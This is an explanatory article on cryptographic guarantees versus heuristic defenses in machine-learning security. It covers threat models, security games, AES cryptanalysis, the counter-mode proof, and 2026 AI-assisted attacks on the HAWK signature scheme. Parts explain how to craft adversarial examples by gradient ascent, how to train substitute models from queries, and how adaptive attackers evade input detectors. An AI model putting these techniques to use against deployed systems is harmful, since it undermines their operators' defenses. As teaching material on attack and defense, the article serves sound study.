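# Cryptographic guarantees and heuristic defenses in machine-learning security

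## What a security guarantee is and what a heuristic defense is

In computer security, a cryptographic guarantee is a claim that every attacker within stated limits will fail, except with a small probability that the designer can specify. A heuristic defense comes with no such claim. People trust it because the attacks tried so far have failed or taken more effort than they were worth. The encryption that protects card payments belongs to the first category. Machine-learning systems are programs whose behavior comes from fitting them to data, not from hand-written rules. Most defenses for them are heuristic, as are older tools such as spam filters and ad blockers.

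Attackers study both kinds of defense and try new attacks. A guarantee already covers any new attack that stays within its stated limits, while a heuristic defense must be tested against each one.

### Threat models

Neither sort of claim has a definite meaning without a threat model, which describes the attacker. Evans (2019), in the lecture slides *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, information, actions and resources, and gives examples from cryptography. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker intercepts encrypted messages (ciphertexts) and wants the original text (the plaintext). In a chosen-plaintext attack, she can also run messages of her choice through the encryption device and see the results, but she never sees the key inside. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, she has a decryption device on the same terms. Designers usually assume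 one of the stronger attackers, because a cipher that withstands her will also withstand someone with less access (*Formal Models for Cryptography*, a course handout from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro).

Cryptographers deliberately leave some dangers out of a security model. Bellare and Rogaway (2005), in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, assume that the secret key stays safe on its owner's computer. A thief who bribes the system administrator or steals the backup tapes defeats the system without attacking the cipher, so a guarantee about the cipher does not by itself guarantee the security of a bank that uses it.

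Machine-learning security has adopted much of this vocabulary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy's entry in an OECD policy catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), lists attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge among its headings. Classifying attackers is a necessary first step, but it does not limit how often they succeed.

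### Security as a game

A secure cipher is hard to define. A cipher is insecure if an attacker can work out the key from a few ciphertexts, but hiding the key is not enough, because she may be able to recover the message, or a part of it that matters, without the key. Bellare and Rogaway describe a customer who sends a broker an encrypted string of bits, one for each stock, with a 1 for "buy". An attacker who learns only the first bit knows whether the customer is buying the first stock, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the customer is buying. The list of possible leaks is endless, so a definition that rules them out one at a time can never be complete.

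Cryptographers define security through a game. A challenger, who stands in for the honest user, picks a secret key at random and flips a coin to choose "left" or "right". The attacker then submits a pair of messages, which must be of equal length because encryption does not normally hide length and a difference would give the answer away. The challenger encrypts the left or right message, depending on the coin, and returns the ciphertext. The attacker can keep submitting pairs until her budget runs out, choosing each based on earlier answers, while the key and coin stay the same. Finally, she guesses how the coin landed.

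An attacker who ignores the ciphertexts altogether will be right half the time, so the measure of success has to be how far she beats guessing. Bellare and Rogaway define her advantage as

advantage = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

An attacker who guesses at random has advantage 0, one who is right three times in four has 0.5, and one who is always right has 1. In the UNCG handout, advantage is the distance between the attacker's success probability and one half, without the factor of 2. This changes only the scale, so the same three attackers have advantages of 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

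This single game covers every leak on the endless list. If a ciphertext revealed whether the message, read as a number, was odd or even, the attacker could submit one odd message and one even message and win every time. The same strategy works for any other property she can detect, so if no attacker gains a noticeable advantage, the cipher leaks nothing noticeable.

The game also exposes flaws in schemes that look sound, such as any cipher that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker picks two messages, X and Y, and submits the pair (X, Y) followed by the pair (Y, Y). The second answer is always an encryption of Y, so the two answers match if the coin came up "right" and differ if it came up "left". Her advantage is 1 after two questions, though she has learned nothing about the key. Bellare and Rogaway show the practical harm with a missile command that sends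 only two messages, "fire" and "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees one launch can match it to the ciphertext that preceded it and read every later order. A secure cipher must therefore mix in fresh randomness or a counter, so that a repeated message looks different each time.

A security guarantee bounds the advantage of every attacker within given resource limits. In Bellare and Rogaway's example, an attacker who uses at most t computing cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most t/2²⁰⁰. With 2¹⁰⁰ cycles, far more than anyone can run, her chance would be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The bound doesn't depend on her method, so unlike a list of defeated attacks, it also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet.

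The bound cannot be zero for a cipher with a short key, because an attacker might guess the key. She can pick an n-bit key at random and test it on a few sample encryptions, then use it if it fits and toss a coin if it does not. Her advantage on Bellare and Rogaway's scale is then 2⁻ⁿ. Claude Shannon showed that perfect secrecy is possible even against unlimited computing power, but only if the key is at least as long as everything it encrypts. Designers of practical ciphers accept a tiny chance of failure so that the key can be short.

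### The key and its length

The attacker in the game knows exactly how the cipher works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Shannon expressed the same principle as "the enemy knows the system". A cipher's design is built into many programs and devices, so a determined attacker will probably discover it. Hiding the design also keeps out reviewers who might find its faults, and leaves users unsure whether the cipher is secure or merely obscure. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledge that government agencies still often hide their ciphers to give attackers one more obstacle.

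Keeping a model's design secret has done little to secure machine learning. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observes that an insider can leak a trained model and that a device's owner can extract one from the device's software. Even an outsider who can only query the model can train a substitute on its answers. Inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too, because different models tend to make many of the same errors.

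When the design is public, security depends on the key. The key's length is the usual security parameter, which a designer raises to exponentially increase the computation an attack needs. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, which is roughly 10¹³ years, or several hundred times the age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the right key halfway through, after about 5 × 10¹² years.

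Each bit added to a key doubles the work of searching for it. If an attacker buys hardware a thousand times faster, the designer can cancel the gain by adding about ten bits, lengthening the key from 128 bits to 138. The honest user hardly notices, because encryption time grows slowly with key length while search time grows exponentially. By the same arithmetic, a machine that needs 10¹³ years to try every 128-bit key would try every 56-bit key in less than a tenth of a second.

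These figures cover only one attack, trying every key. A mathematical shortcut could make them irrelevant, and nobody has proved that practical ciphers have no such shortcut. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, stress that a cryptographic guarantee depends on a model of the attacker, adequate key sizes and a hardness assumption, which is an unproven claim that nobody can efficiently solve some precisely stated problem. A proof called a reduction ties the security of many schemes to such a problem, but confidence in the standard cipher AES rests more on its having withstood years of public attempts to break it. These conditions can fail. Legal limits on key length weakened the cryptography that American firms could export, and someone almost certainly rigged the parameters of Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard generator of random-looking numbers, in a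 way that bypassed the arguments for its security.

### Heuristic defenses and adaptive attacks

Before cryptographers had definitions of this kind, they worked by trial and repair. A designer proposed a cipher, looked for attacks, fixed any flaws he found, and repeated the process until he felt confident enough to ship it. Bellare and Rogaway point out that a designer working this way never knows whether the design is right or when it is finished. Heuristic defenses are developed the same way. The evidence for such a defense is that the attacks tried so far have failed or required substantial resources, but no argument covers every attack its threat model allows.

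A heuristic defense can still be worth having. Papernot cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who points out that no real-world system is perfectly secure, just as burglars can break into most houses. Householders want to make burglary hard enough that protection and recovery are in sensible balance. A defense that makes attacks harder may achieve that balance, provided someone has measured how much harder it makes them for attackers who know about the defense.

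How the testers attacked therefore matters a great deal. A fixed attack comes from a list drawn up without regard to the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows the defense and tries to get around it. Evans makes this distinction for detectors, which are programs that screen a model's inputs. His "oblivious" attacker knows everything about the model but is unaware of the detector, while his adaptive attacker knows both.

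A spam filter shows how much the two tests can differ. The operator of an online forum collects 1,000 spam messages and writes a filter that blocks any message containing one of their stock phrases, such as "free money". It catches all 1,000. A spammer who suspects how the filter works writes "fr3e money" and gets through, so the operator adds the new spelling. But if each of the phrase's nine letters can take any of three forms and readers can still make out the phrase, there are 3⁹, or 19,683, ways to write it, and the filter blocks two of them. The operator could instead accept only messages from a fixed menu. Changing the spelling would then no longer help the spammer, but members could no longer write their own messages.

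The perfect score was accurate for the collection but gave almost no information about how the filter would handle the spammer's next message. Papernot describes this as the difference between average and worst-case performance. Engineers usually test a model on a sample and report the average, whereas an attacker picks the strategy that works best for her. It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. An owner who plants a hidden mark in a model to recognize stolen copies must commit to the mark before the thief tries to remove it. When an attacker has planted a hidden trigger, the defender moves second and, in Papernot's judgment, has the easier job.

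### Neural networks and adversarial examples

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that labels images takes the brightness of every pixel as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by a table of weights, adds another set of adjustable numbers, and applies a simple step such as replacing every negative result with zero. The last layer produces one score per label, and the program reports the label with the highest score. Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. A loss function measures how far the scores for labelled examples are from the correct labels. The computer uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce that loss, makes the adjustment, and repeats the process many times. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that make the average of L(f_θ(x), y) small, where x is an example,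 y its correct label, f_θ the network and L the loss. The procedure assumes that later inputs will resemble the training examples. Papernot imagines an insurer's model with three labels, for high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. Given the records of a patient whose only complaint is nearsightedness, the model must still output one of the three labels.

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gives the wrong output. In one of Evans's definitions, it is an input x′ within a small distance ε of an ordinary input x for which the model's answer changes. For images, a common choice is to limit how much any single pixel can change. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, every pixel may move by up to 8 levels, which a viewer will barely notice. To find such an image, an attacker can compute gradients as in training, but hold the weights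 fixed and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the network adds up the effects of thousands of these changes. The definition needs the limit ε because without it a photograph of a dog would count as an altered photograph of a cat. Even with the limit, it assumes that a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. Evans also considers a definition based on the true label of x′, but notes that anyone who could determine the true label of every input would not need the classifier.

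### What to ask of a defense

A defense can be judged by what it promises, what the promise rests on, and what happens after a break. "No attacker with this budget gains more than this advantage" covers every attacker within the budget, including those the designer has never met, while "the filter stopped every attack we tried" covers only the attacks tested. A promise may rest on a secret key and a hardness assumption that outsiders have examined for years. It may also rest on a record of failed attacks, on a design that has not leaked yet, or on nobody having had a good reason to attack it.

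The consequences of a break vary just as widely, and they can be worse for cryptography than for a heuristic defense. The forum operator can update his filter the same evening, although some spam will have got through by then. A bank that loses a key can issue another. If the cipher itself fails, the bank can replace it too, but the replacement does not protect old ciphertexts, which anyone who stored them can now read.

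## How AES and public-key encryption earn trust

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking defenses of machine-learning models, described two sources of trust in cryptography in *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Some schemes come with a proof that anyone who breaks them can also solve a mathematical problem that no one has yet been able to solve. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has no such proof, but people trust it because attempts to break it have failed for some 25 years. Secure web connections commonly use both kinds of scheme. The browser and the website agree on a secret key by a public-key method, then encrypt the page with a cipher such as AES.

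### Hard problems behind public-key encryption

A shopper visiting a website for the first time shares no secret key with it. Public-key cryptography works without one by using operations that are easy to carry out and, as far as anyone knows, hard to undo. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover such primes from their product in a reasonable time. The encryption scheme RSA relies on the difficulty of this task, called factoring.

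Another such operation is raising a number g to a power x and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. This is easy even when x has hundreds of digits. Working back from the remainder to x is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows an efficient method for large, well-chosen primes. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman used the operation to let strangers agree on a key. For example, with p = 23 and g = 5, Alice picks the secret 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Bob picks the secret 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 8 and 19 but not the secrets. She could find them by trying every power of 5, but there are far too many to try when the prime has 600 digits.

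She may not need to find either secret, though. It would be enough to learn something about the number they share. Designers therefore often rely on a stronger claim, the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption, which Judson and Feigenbaum set out formally. Let x, y and z be random, and let A be any efficient algorithm that outputs 0 or 1. Then

| Pr[A(gˣ, gʸ, gˣʸ) = 1] − Pr[A(gˣ, gʸ, gᶻ) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

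Here n is the security parameter, and negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in n. In words, nobody can efficiently tell the shared number from a random one. Whether this is true depends on the set of numbers the designer uses. It is false if g generates all the nonzero remainders modulo p, as 5 does modulo 23. This is because a quick test shows whether a remainder is a square, and gˣʸ is a square three times in four, while gᶻ is a square half the time. Designers avoid the problem by working only with the squares, or with points on an elliptic curve.

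Taher Elgamal turned the key exchange into an encryption scheme. Bob publishes gʸ. To send him a message m, Alice picks a fresh x and sends gˣ together with m × gˣʸ. Bob computes gˣʸ from gˣ and his secret y, and divides it out to recover m. If gˣʸ were replaced by a random member of the set, gᶻ, the product would also be random and would carry no information about m. So if an attacker can learn anything about m from the real ciphertext, they can tell gˣʸ from gᶻ, and the assumption is false.

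A reduction like this one replaces a question about a whole encryption scheme with a question about a single formula. Judson and Feigenbaum call such assumptions "separable", because their truth does not depend on whether someone uses the scheme for banking or for private messages. Mathematicians can study the formula on its own, and their confidence in it carries over to everything built on it. The reduction does not show that the formula is true, and a new insight could still refute it. Proofs about RSA-based schemes typically assume that RSA's own operation is hard to reverse, not just that factoring is hard, because anyone who can factor can break RSA but nobody has proved the converse.

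Security also depends on what kind of computer the attacker has. Cryptographers' standard model assumes an ordinary computer, but in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor integers and find discrete logarithms efficiently. Once someone builds such a machine, schemes that rely on the difficulty of these problems will be insecure, even though their security proofs will still be correct.

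### A proof for counter mode

Reductions also help with AES, although they cannot justify AES itself. AES is a block cipher, which means that it encrypts exactly one block of fixed size, in this case 128 bits, or 16 bytes. To encrypt anything longer, a designer needs a recipe called a mode of operation. In counter mode, the sender encrypts a running count and combines the result with the message:

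Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(counter + i)

Pᵢ is the i-th block of the message, E_K is the block cipher with key K, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, giving 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Applying ⊕ with the same string twice restores the original, so the receiver recovers the message by encrypting the same counts and combining the results with the ciphertext. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, worked out exactly how secure this method is. Rogaway (2011), in *Evaluation of Some Blockcipher Modes of Operation*, a study for the Japanese government, restates their result in the form used here.

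The proof assumes that the block cipher looks random. For each key, AES is a permutation of the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, meaning that no two inputs give the same output (otherwise nobody could decrypt). Imagine a sealed box that contains either AES with a random key or a permutation drawn at random from all those that exist. A tester B feeds blocks into the box, sees what comes out, and finally outputs 1 or 0. Her advantage is

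Adv(B) = Pr[B outputs 1 with AES] − Pr[B outputs 1 with a random permutation]

The theorem concerns an attacker A who tries to tell counter-mode ciphertexts from random bits of the same length. If A cannot do this, she cannot win the left-or-right game either, because anyone who can tell "left" ciphertexts from "right" ones can tell at least one of the two from random bits.

Suppose first that the box holds a random function, which returns 128 fresh random bits for every new input. The counter never repeats, so each message block is XORed with a fresh random string, and the resulting ciphertext is random. A's advantage is therefore exactly zero, however much computing power she has.

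Now put a random permutation in the box. It differs from the random function in only one respect, which is that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Suppose A's messages take up q blocks of n bits. Among q outputs of a random function there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. The chance of any match is therefore at most q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. Until a match occurs the two boxes behave identically, so swapping one for the other changes A's chance of outputting 1 by at most that amount. Cryptographers call this step the switching lemma. For n = 128 and q = 2⁴⁸, the term is

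2⁹⁶ / 2¹²⁹ = 2⁻³³

or about one in 8.6 billion, after the user has encrypted 4.5 petabytes of data under one key.

The last step is to put AES in the box. Suppose A has advantage ε against counter mode with AES. Then B can use A to test the box. She runs A, and whenever A submits a message, B feeds the next counts into the box, combines the outputs with the message, and hands A the result. At the end she copies A's answer. If the box holds AES, A has been attacking real counter mode. If it holds a random permutation, A's behavior is within q²/2ⁿ⁺¹ of what it would be on random bits. Therefore

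Adv(B) ≥ ε − q²/2ⁿ⁺¹

B makes q queries to the box and takes hardly longer than A. Anyone who could attack 4.5 petabytes of counter-mode traffic with an advantage of one in a thousand could also tell AES from a random permutation with almost the same advantage, and nobody has published a practical way to do that. The argument does not depend on how A works, so it applies to any method of attack.

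The q² term reflects a real weakness. An attacker who knows the messages can recover the strings that hid them and look for a repeat, which random bits would eventually contain but counter mode never produces. With AES's 128-bit blocks, the term reaches one half after 2⁶⁴ blocks, and the guarantee is then useless. With 64-bit blocks, this happens after 2³² blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, which a busy server can send in a few minutes.

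### What the theorem leaves to AES and to the user

Only the 2⁻³³ part of the bound on ε is proved. The other part, B's advantage against AES, is only believed to be small. Rogaway illustrates how this belief might be made explicit, with an advantage below 2⁻¹⁰ for anyone with at most 2⁵⁰ queries and 2⁹⁰ units of time. He adds that nobody knows how to prove such a statement, and he sees little value in conjecturing exact figures. If AES turns out not to resemble a random permutation, the theorem offers no assurance.

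The theorem also covers only privacy, the property in its definition. Suppose a customer encrypts a payment order for $100, and a thief knows where the amount sits in the message. In the usual computer encoding, the characters "1" and "9" differ in a single bit. She flips that bit of the ciphertext, and the bank decrypts an order for $900. She has learned nothing secret, so the theorem still holds. The standard remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the ciphertext with a second secret key and that an attacker cannot forge.

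The guarantee also fails if users break its rules. If a program restarts its counter and encrypts two messages with the same counts, combining the two ciphertexts cancels the hiding strings and leaves P ⊕ P′, the bitwise difference between the messages. Anyone who knows one message can then read the other. Rogaway accepts that this is a serious hazard but points out that other modes also fail when users ignore the directions.

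### From DES to an open competition

The proof assumes that the block cipher is secure, and the evidence for that assumption is of a different kind. The first public standard was DES, the Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history, describes DES as a joint effort by IBM, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST. IBM's Horst Feistel had invented the family of ciphers that DES belongs to. The designers published the cipher but not the reasons for their choices, and outsiders wondered whether the NSA had planted a weakness.

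Years of public attacks on DES eased much of that suspicion. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two messages passes through a cipher. DES resisted it unusually well, and IBM later revealed that its designers had known of the method in 1974 and strengthened DES against it. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which could recover a DES key from about 2⁴³ messages with their ciphertexts, more than most attackers could collect. DES was eventually broken in practice because its 56-bit key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that decrypted a DES message in 56 hours by trying keys.

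NIST had already begun to look for a successor, this time in the open. It announced the project in January 1997 and called for submissions that September, according to its *Status Report on the First Round*. Each cipher had to be public and royalty-free worldwide, with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. In August 1998 NIST accepted 15 candidates from around the world and asked the public to comment on them. The competing teams had good reason to look for faults in each other's work. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists the five finalists as MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000 and made it the standard in 2001. Smid, who was responsible for the work at NIST, calls it a cooperative effort of government,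 industry and universities in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021).

NIST promised in the AES standard to reevaluate the cipher every five years. Two decades later, it published *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021), which notes that NIST had not previously drawn together what researchers had learned about AES. The review cites an estimate that AES had been worth more than $250 billion to the economy over 20 years. Practically every modern 64-bit processor has built-in instructions for it. Such wide use gave many people a reason to try to break AES, which makes the record of failed attacks stronger evidence of its security.

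### How AES works and why known attacks fail

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid and transforms the grid in 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. Each round first replaces every byte using a fixed table, then shifts the rows sideways by different amounts, mixes the four bytes of each column (except in the last round), and combines the grid with 16 bytes derived from the key.

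These steps serve two aims that Shannon named confusion and diffusion. Confusion means making the relation between key and ciphertext too complicated to solve. In AES it comes from the table, because every other operation is linear. Without the table, an attacker could write the cipher as a set of linear equations and solve them for the key with elementary algebra. Diffusion means spreading the influence of each part of the message over the whole block. If one byte of the input changes, the column mixing in the first round spreads the change to four bytes. The row shift in the second round moves those four bytes into different columns, and the next column mixing spreads the change to all 16.

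Daemen and Rijmen chose the steps so they could calculate how well the cipher resists the attacks that had weakened DES. In a differential attack, the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for an output difference that appears more often than chance would predict. When two unequal bytes go through the AES table, any given output difference has a probability of at most 2⁻⁶. The designers proved that the difference must pass through at least 25 such table lookups in any four consecutive rounds. The usual estimate multiplies these probabilities, which gives any single path through four rounds a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible blocks, so the attacker could never gather enough pairs to notice the effect. A similar calculation covers linear attacks, which look for combinations of message, ciphertext and key bits that come out as 0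 slightly more often than 1.

These arguments rule out particular methods of attack, but as Carlini says in the interview, they would not stop an attack built on a different idea. AES resembles a heuristic defense in that respect. It differs from most heuristic defenses because people have attacked it for longer and harder, and can say more precisely how far they got.

### When is a cipher broken?

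Attackers usually start with a weakened cipher that has fewer rounds and work upward. For five rounds of AES, Mouha lists an attack that recovers part of the key with about 2²¹·⁵ encryptions, which a laptop can do in under a second. The attack listed for seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 needs 2⁹⁹ encryptions and about 2⁹⁷ chosen messages. A 2026 attack found with AI assistance also reaches only seven rounds. The remaining three rounds are the cipher's security margin. The steep rise between five rounds and seven shows why designers value a few extra rounds, though Mouha warns against reading too much into any single measure of security.

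For more than a decade nobody published an attack on all ten rounds that beat trying every key. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) then described an attack that recovers an AES-128 key with the work of 2¹²⁶·¹ encryptions instead of 2¹²⁸. The fastest attack in Mouha's review takes 2¹²⁵·⁸⁷ and needs 2⁷² chosen messages. A biclique is a structure that lets the attacker share part of the calculation among many keys. The attacker still tests every key but recomputes only some of the rounds for each one, so the method can never gain more than a small constant factor. On the machine imagined earlier, which tries 10¹⁸ keys a second, the search falls from about 10 trillion years to between 2 and 3 trillion.

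The Register (2011) reported the result under a headline that called AES "broken", and so many readers complained that the site added an explanation. The article also said that there was no better cipher to switch to. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack on it is faster than trying every key. Carlini defends this strict usage because attacks only get better. He roughly estimates that a determined individual can manage 2⁶⁰ operations and a nation perhaps 2⁸⁰. An attack that takes 2¹²⁶ operations needs about 70 trillion times more work than the nation could manage, so it is a break only in theory. But if the work required began to fall, users would have time to move to another cipher before anyone could read their messages.

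Some attacks do better under a different threat model. In a related-key attack, the attacker sees encryptions under several unknown keys and knows, or even chooses, the mathematical relation between them. Mouha lists one that breaks all 14 rounds of AES-256 with 2⁹⁹·⁵ work, far less than the best single-key attack on AES-128. A program that draws its keys at random never gives the attacker such related keys. Rogaway observes that the attack does not affect the counter-mode theorem, which uses a single random key.

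An attacker who needs only one of many users' keys is a more realistic problem. If 2³² people encrypt the same known block, each under a separate 128-bit key, the attacker can compare each trial encryption with all 2³² ciphertexts and expect to find a key after about 2⁹⁶ trials. Mouha warns that multi-key attacks can drastically weaken security claims, although a well-chosen mode of operation may prevent them.

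### Why a cipher is easier to study than most systems

AES has a short, exact specification. Any two correct programs give the same output for the same key and input, so researchers can be sure they are attacking the same cipher. They can also check each other's claims, because an attack either recovers keys with less work than trying every key or doesn't. Versions with fewer rounds let them make measurable progress long before anyone threatens the full cipher.

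The goal is equally narrow. In its call for submissions, NIST asked how far a cipher's output could be distinguished from a random permutation, and nobody needs AES to do anything else well. Carlini contrasts this with machine learning, where a model must be useful before it is secure, and he suspects that this would make the same long process of attack and repair harder. Because only the key is secret, an attacker can practice on her own copy of AES for years without learning anything about the key a bank has just chosen.

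Users can also add safety with little extra computation, because a longer key increases the attacker's work far more than their own. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 adds four rounds, a 40 percent increase, and squares the number of keys to search. Carlini remarks that even if an attack reduced the work of breaking AES-256 to 2¹⁰⁰ operations, its users would still be safe.

### Stolen keys, faulty code and deceived users

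In the counter-mode proof, the tester sees only what goes into the box and what comes out, but real attackers can observe more. Some AES programs keep the substitution table in memory, where recently used entries load faster, so encryption time can reveal something about the key. Cryptographers call such leaks side channels. Attackers can also interfere with the calculation. Mouha's example is Rowhammer, a technique for flipping bits in a computer's memory without accessing them directly. The processor's built-in AES instructions avoid the table-timing problem, but a proof about permutations cannot establish whether a particular device leaks.

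Ordinary programming mistakes can be worse. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used for encryption. A visitor could send a short message and claim it was much longer. The server didn't check the length, so it replied with the message plus whatever was next to it in memory, which could include secret keys. An attacker who obtained a key this way could decrypt without any cryptanalysis.

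An attacker can also steal secrets by deceiving users, without obtaining a key. If a customer follows a link to a convincing copy of her bank's website and types her password, encryption hides the password from everyone else on the network, but the thief who runs the copy can read it.

In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier repeats an argument he has made since 2000, that cryptography is badly suited to the main problems of network security, including denial-of-service attacks, viruses, identity theft and stolen credit-card numbers. A flood of requests can overwhelm a server whether or not the requests are encrypted. A shop has to decrypt card numbers to charge them, so an intruder on its computers may find them in readable form. Putting the mathematics to use also requires software, hardware, a network and people to operate it, and each adds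 weaknesses. Schneier still considers cryptography necessary because it prevents certain attacks and some forms of mass surveillance. Outside cryptography, he sees a fast arms race in which the advantage can shift from defender to attacker overnight. He adds that AI has shown a superhuman ability to find and exploit software flaws but is not advancing cryptography.

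## AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, AES and Classic McEliece in 2026

In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. SIKE had spent more than four years in NIST's competition to replace RSA and Diffie-Hellman. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. Each user also had to publish where the map sent certain points, and Castryck and Decru found a way to reconstruct the map from that information. The attack took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

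That post describes two newer attacks, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed with its language model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, another candidate in a NIST competition, and the other improved an existing attack on a shortened version of AES. In August 2026 a separate group published an attack on Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme already in use.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

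HAWK is a digital signature scheme. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Browsers check the identity of websites this way. A large quantum computer could forge most of today's signatures, so in 2022 NIST asked for new schemes. Forty entered the first round, and HAWK was one of nine to reach the third round, in May 2026. It was fast and compact. According to Hawk, the design team's website, the smaller version proposed for use had a 1,024-byte public key and 555-byte signatures.

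HAWK hides a lattice, a regular grid of points. In the plane, the points with whole-number coordinates form a lattice, and adding and subtracting copies of the arrows (2, 1) and (3, 2) reaches every one of them. HAWK's private key is a set of arrows like these, and its public key is a table of their squared lengths and of the products that fix the angles between them. For these two arrows, the squared lengths are 5 and 13, and the product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. An attacker who sees only 5, 8 and 13 can forge signatures if she finds any arrows that fit those numbers. Finding them is easy in the plane, but the proposed versions of HAWK use 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions.

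*HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), by Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already shown that an attacker who knows an unexpected symmetry of the lattice could recover the key in at most about the square root of the expected time, which halves the number of bits of security. A symmetry here is a way of rearranging the lattice's points that keeps every distance the same. It remained unclear whether anyone could find a suitable symmetry from the public key.

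Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, showed how to find one. The entries in a HAWK key are polynomials in a symbol ζ. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns 3 + 2ζ + 5ζ², for example, into 3 − 2ζ + 5ζ². If τ stands for this sign flip and B for the private key, a two-by-two table of polynomials, the attacker looks for

V = B⁻¹ τ(B)

which measures how the flip changes the key. She does not know B, but she can write down two conditions that V must satisfy. Flipping the signs twice changes nothing, so τ(V) must be the inverse of V. The inverse of a two-by-two table with determinant 1 contains the same four entries, with two swapped and two negated, so this condition is a simple linear equation. The other condition links V to the public key and is also linear.

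The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key. It has half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest nonzero vectors. Once the attacker finds V, van Gent and Pulles's method gives her a working private key. Previous attacks on related problems used a different symmetry, complex conjugation, which does not produce a lattice with so few dimensions.

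### What HAWK lost

Finding a shortest vector takes time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a smaller lattice makes a great difference. Straznickas and Weis compare their attack with the best one that HAWK's designers had known about:

| Version | Dimension of the hard step | Estimated cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 → 129 | 2⁶² → 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2¹⁵⁰ → 2¹⁰⁸ |
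| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2²⁸⁸ → 2¹⁸² |

The attack complexities for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are counts of the elementary logic operations in a whole attack. Those for HAWK-256 come from a cruder formula for a single run of the hard step. Anthropic's announcement gives the starting figure for HAWK-256 as 2⁶⁴.

HAWK-512 therefore lost 42 bits of security, which means the attack takes about four trillion times fewer operations. Anthropic describes the loss as half the key strength, which is closer to a second, unproven estimate in the paper. That estimate uses the same kind of approximation as the designers' analysis and puts the attack at about 2⁸¹ operations for HAWK-512 and 2¹⁴⁷ for HAWK-1024. Carlini's rough limit for a nation was 2⁸⁰ operations, so on this estimate HAWK-512 would have had almost no margin left. Both estimates leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which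 would make a real attack harder.

Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack. They generated two HAWK-256 public keys with the designers' software and recovered a working private key for each, in a few hours per key on a 96-core server. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a challenge, and the researchers did not attempt HAWK-512. The designers' software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys, and the HAWK team, which had received the attack in June, confirmed the result. As of 29 July, the day after publication, The Hacker News (2026) had not found any independent reproduction.

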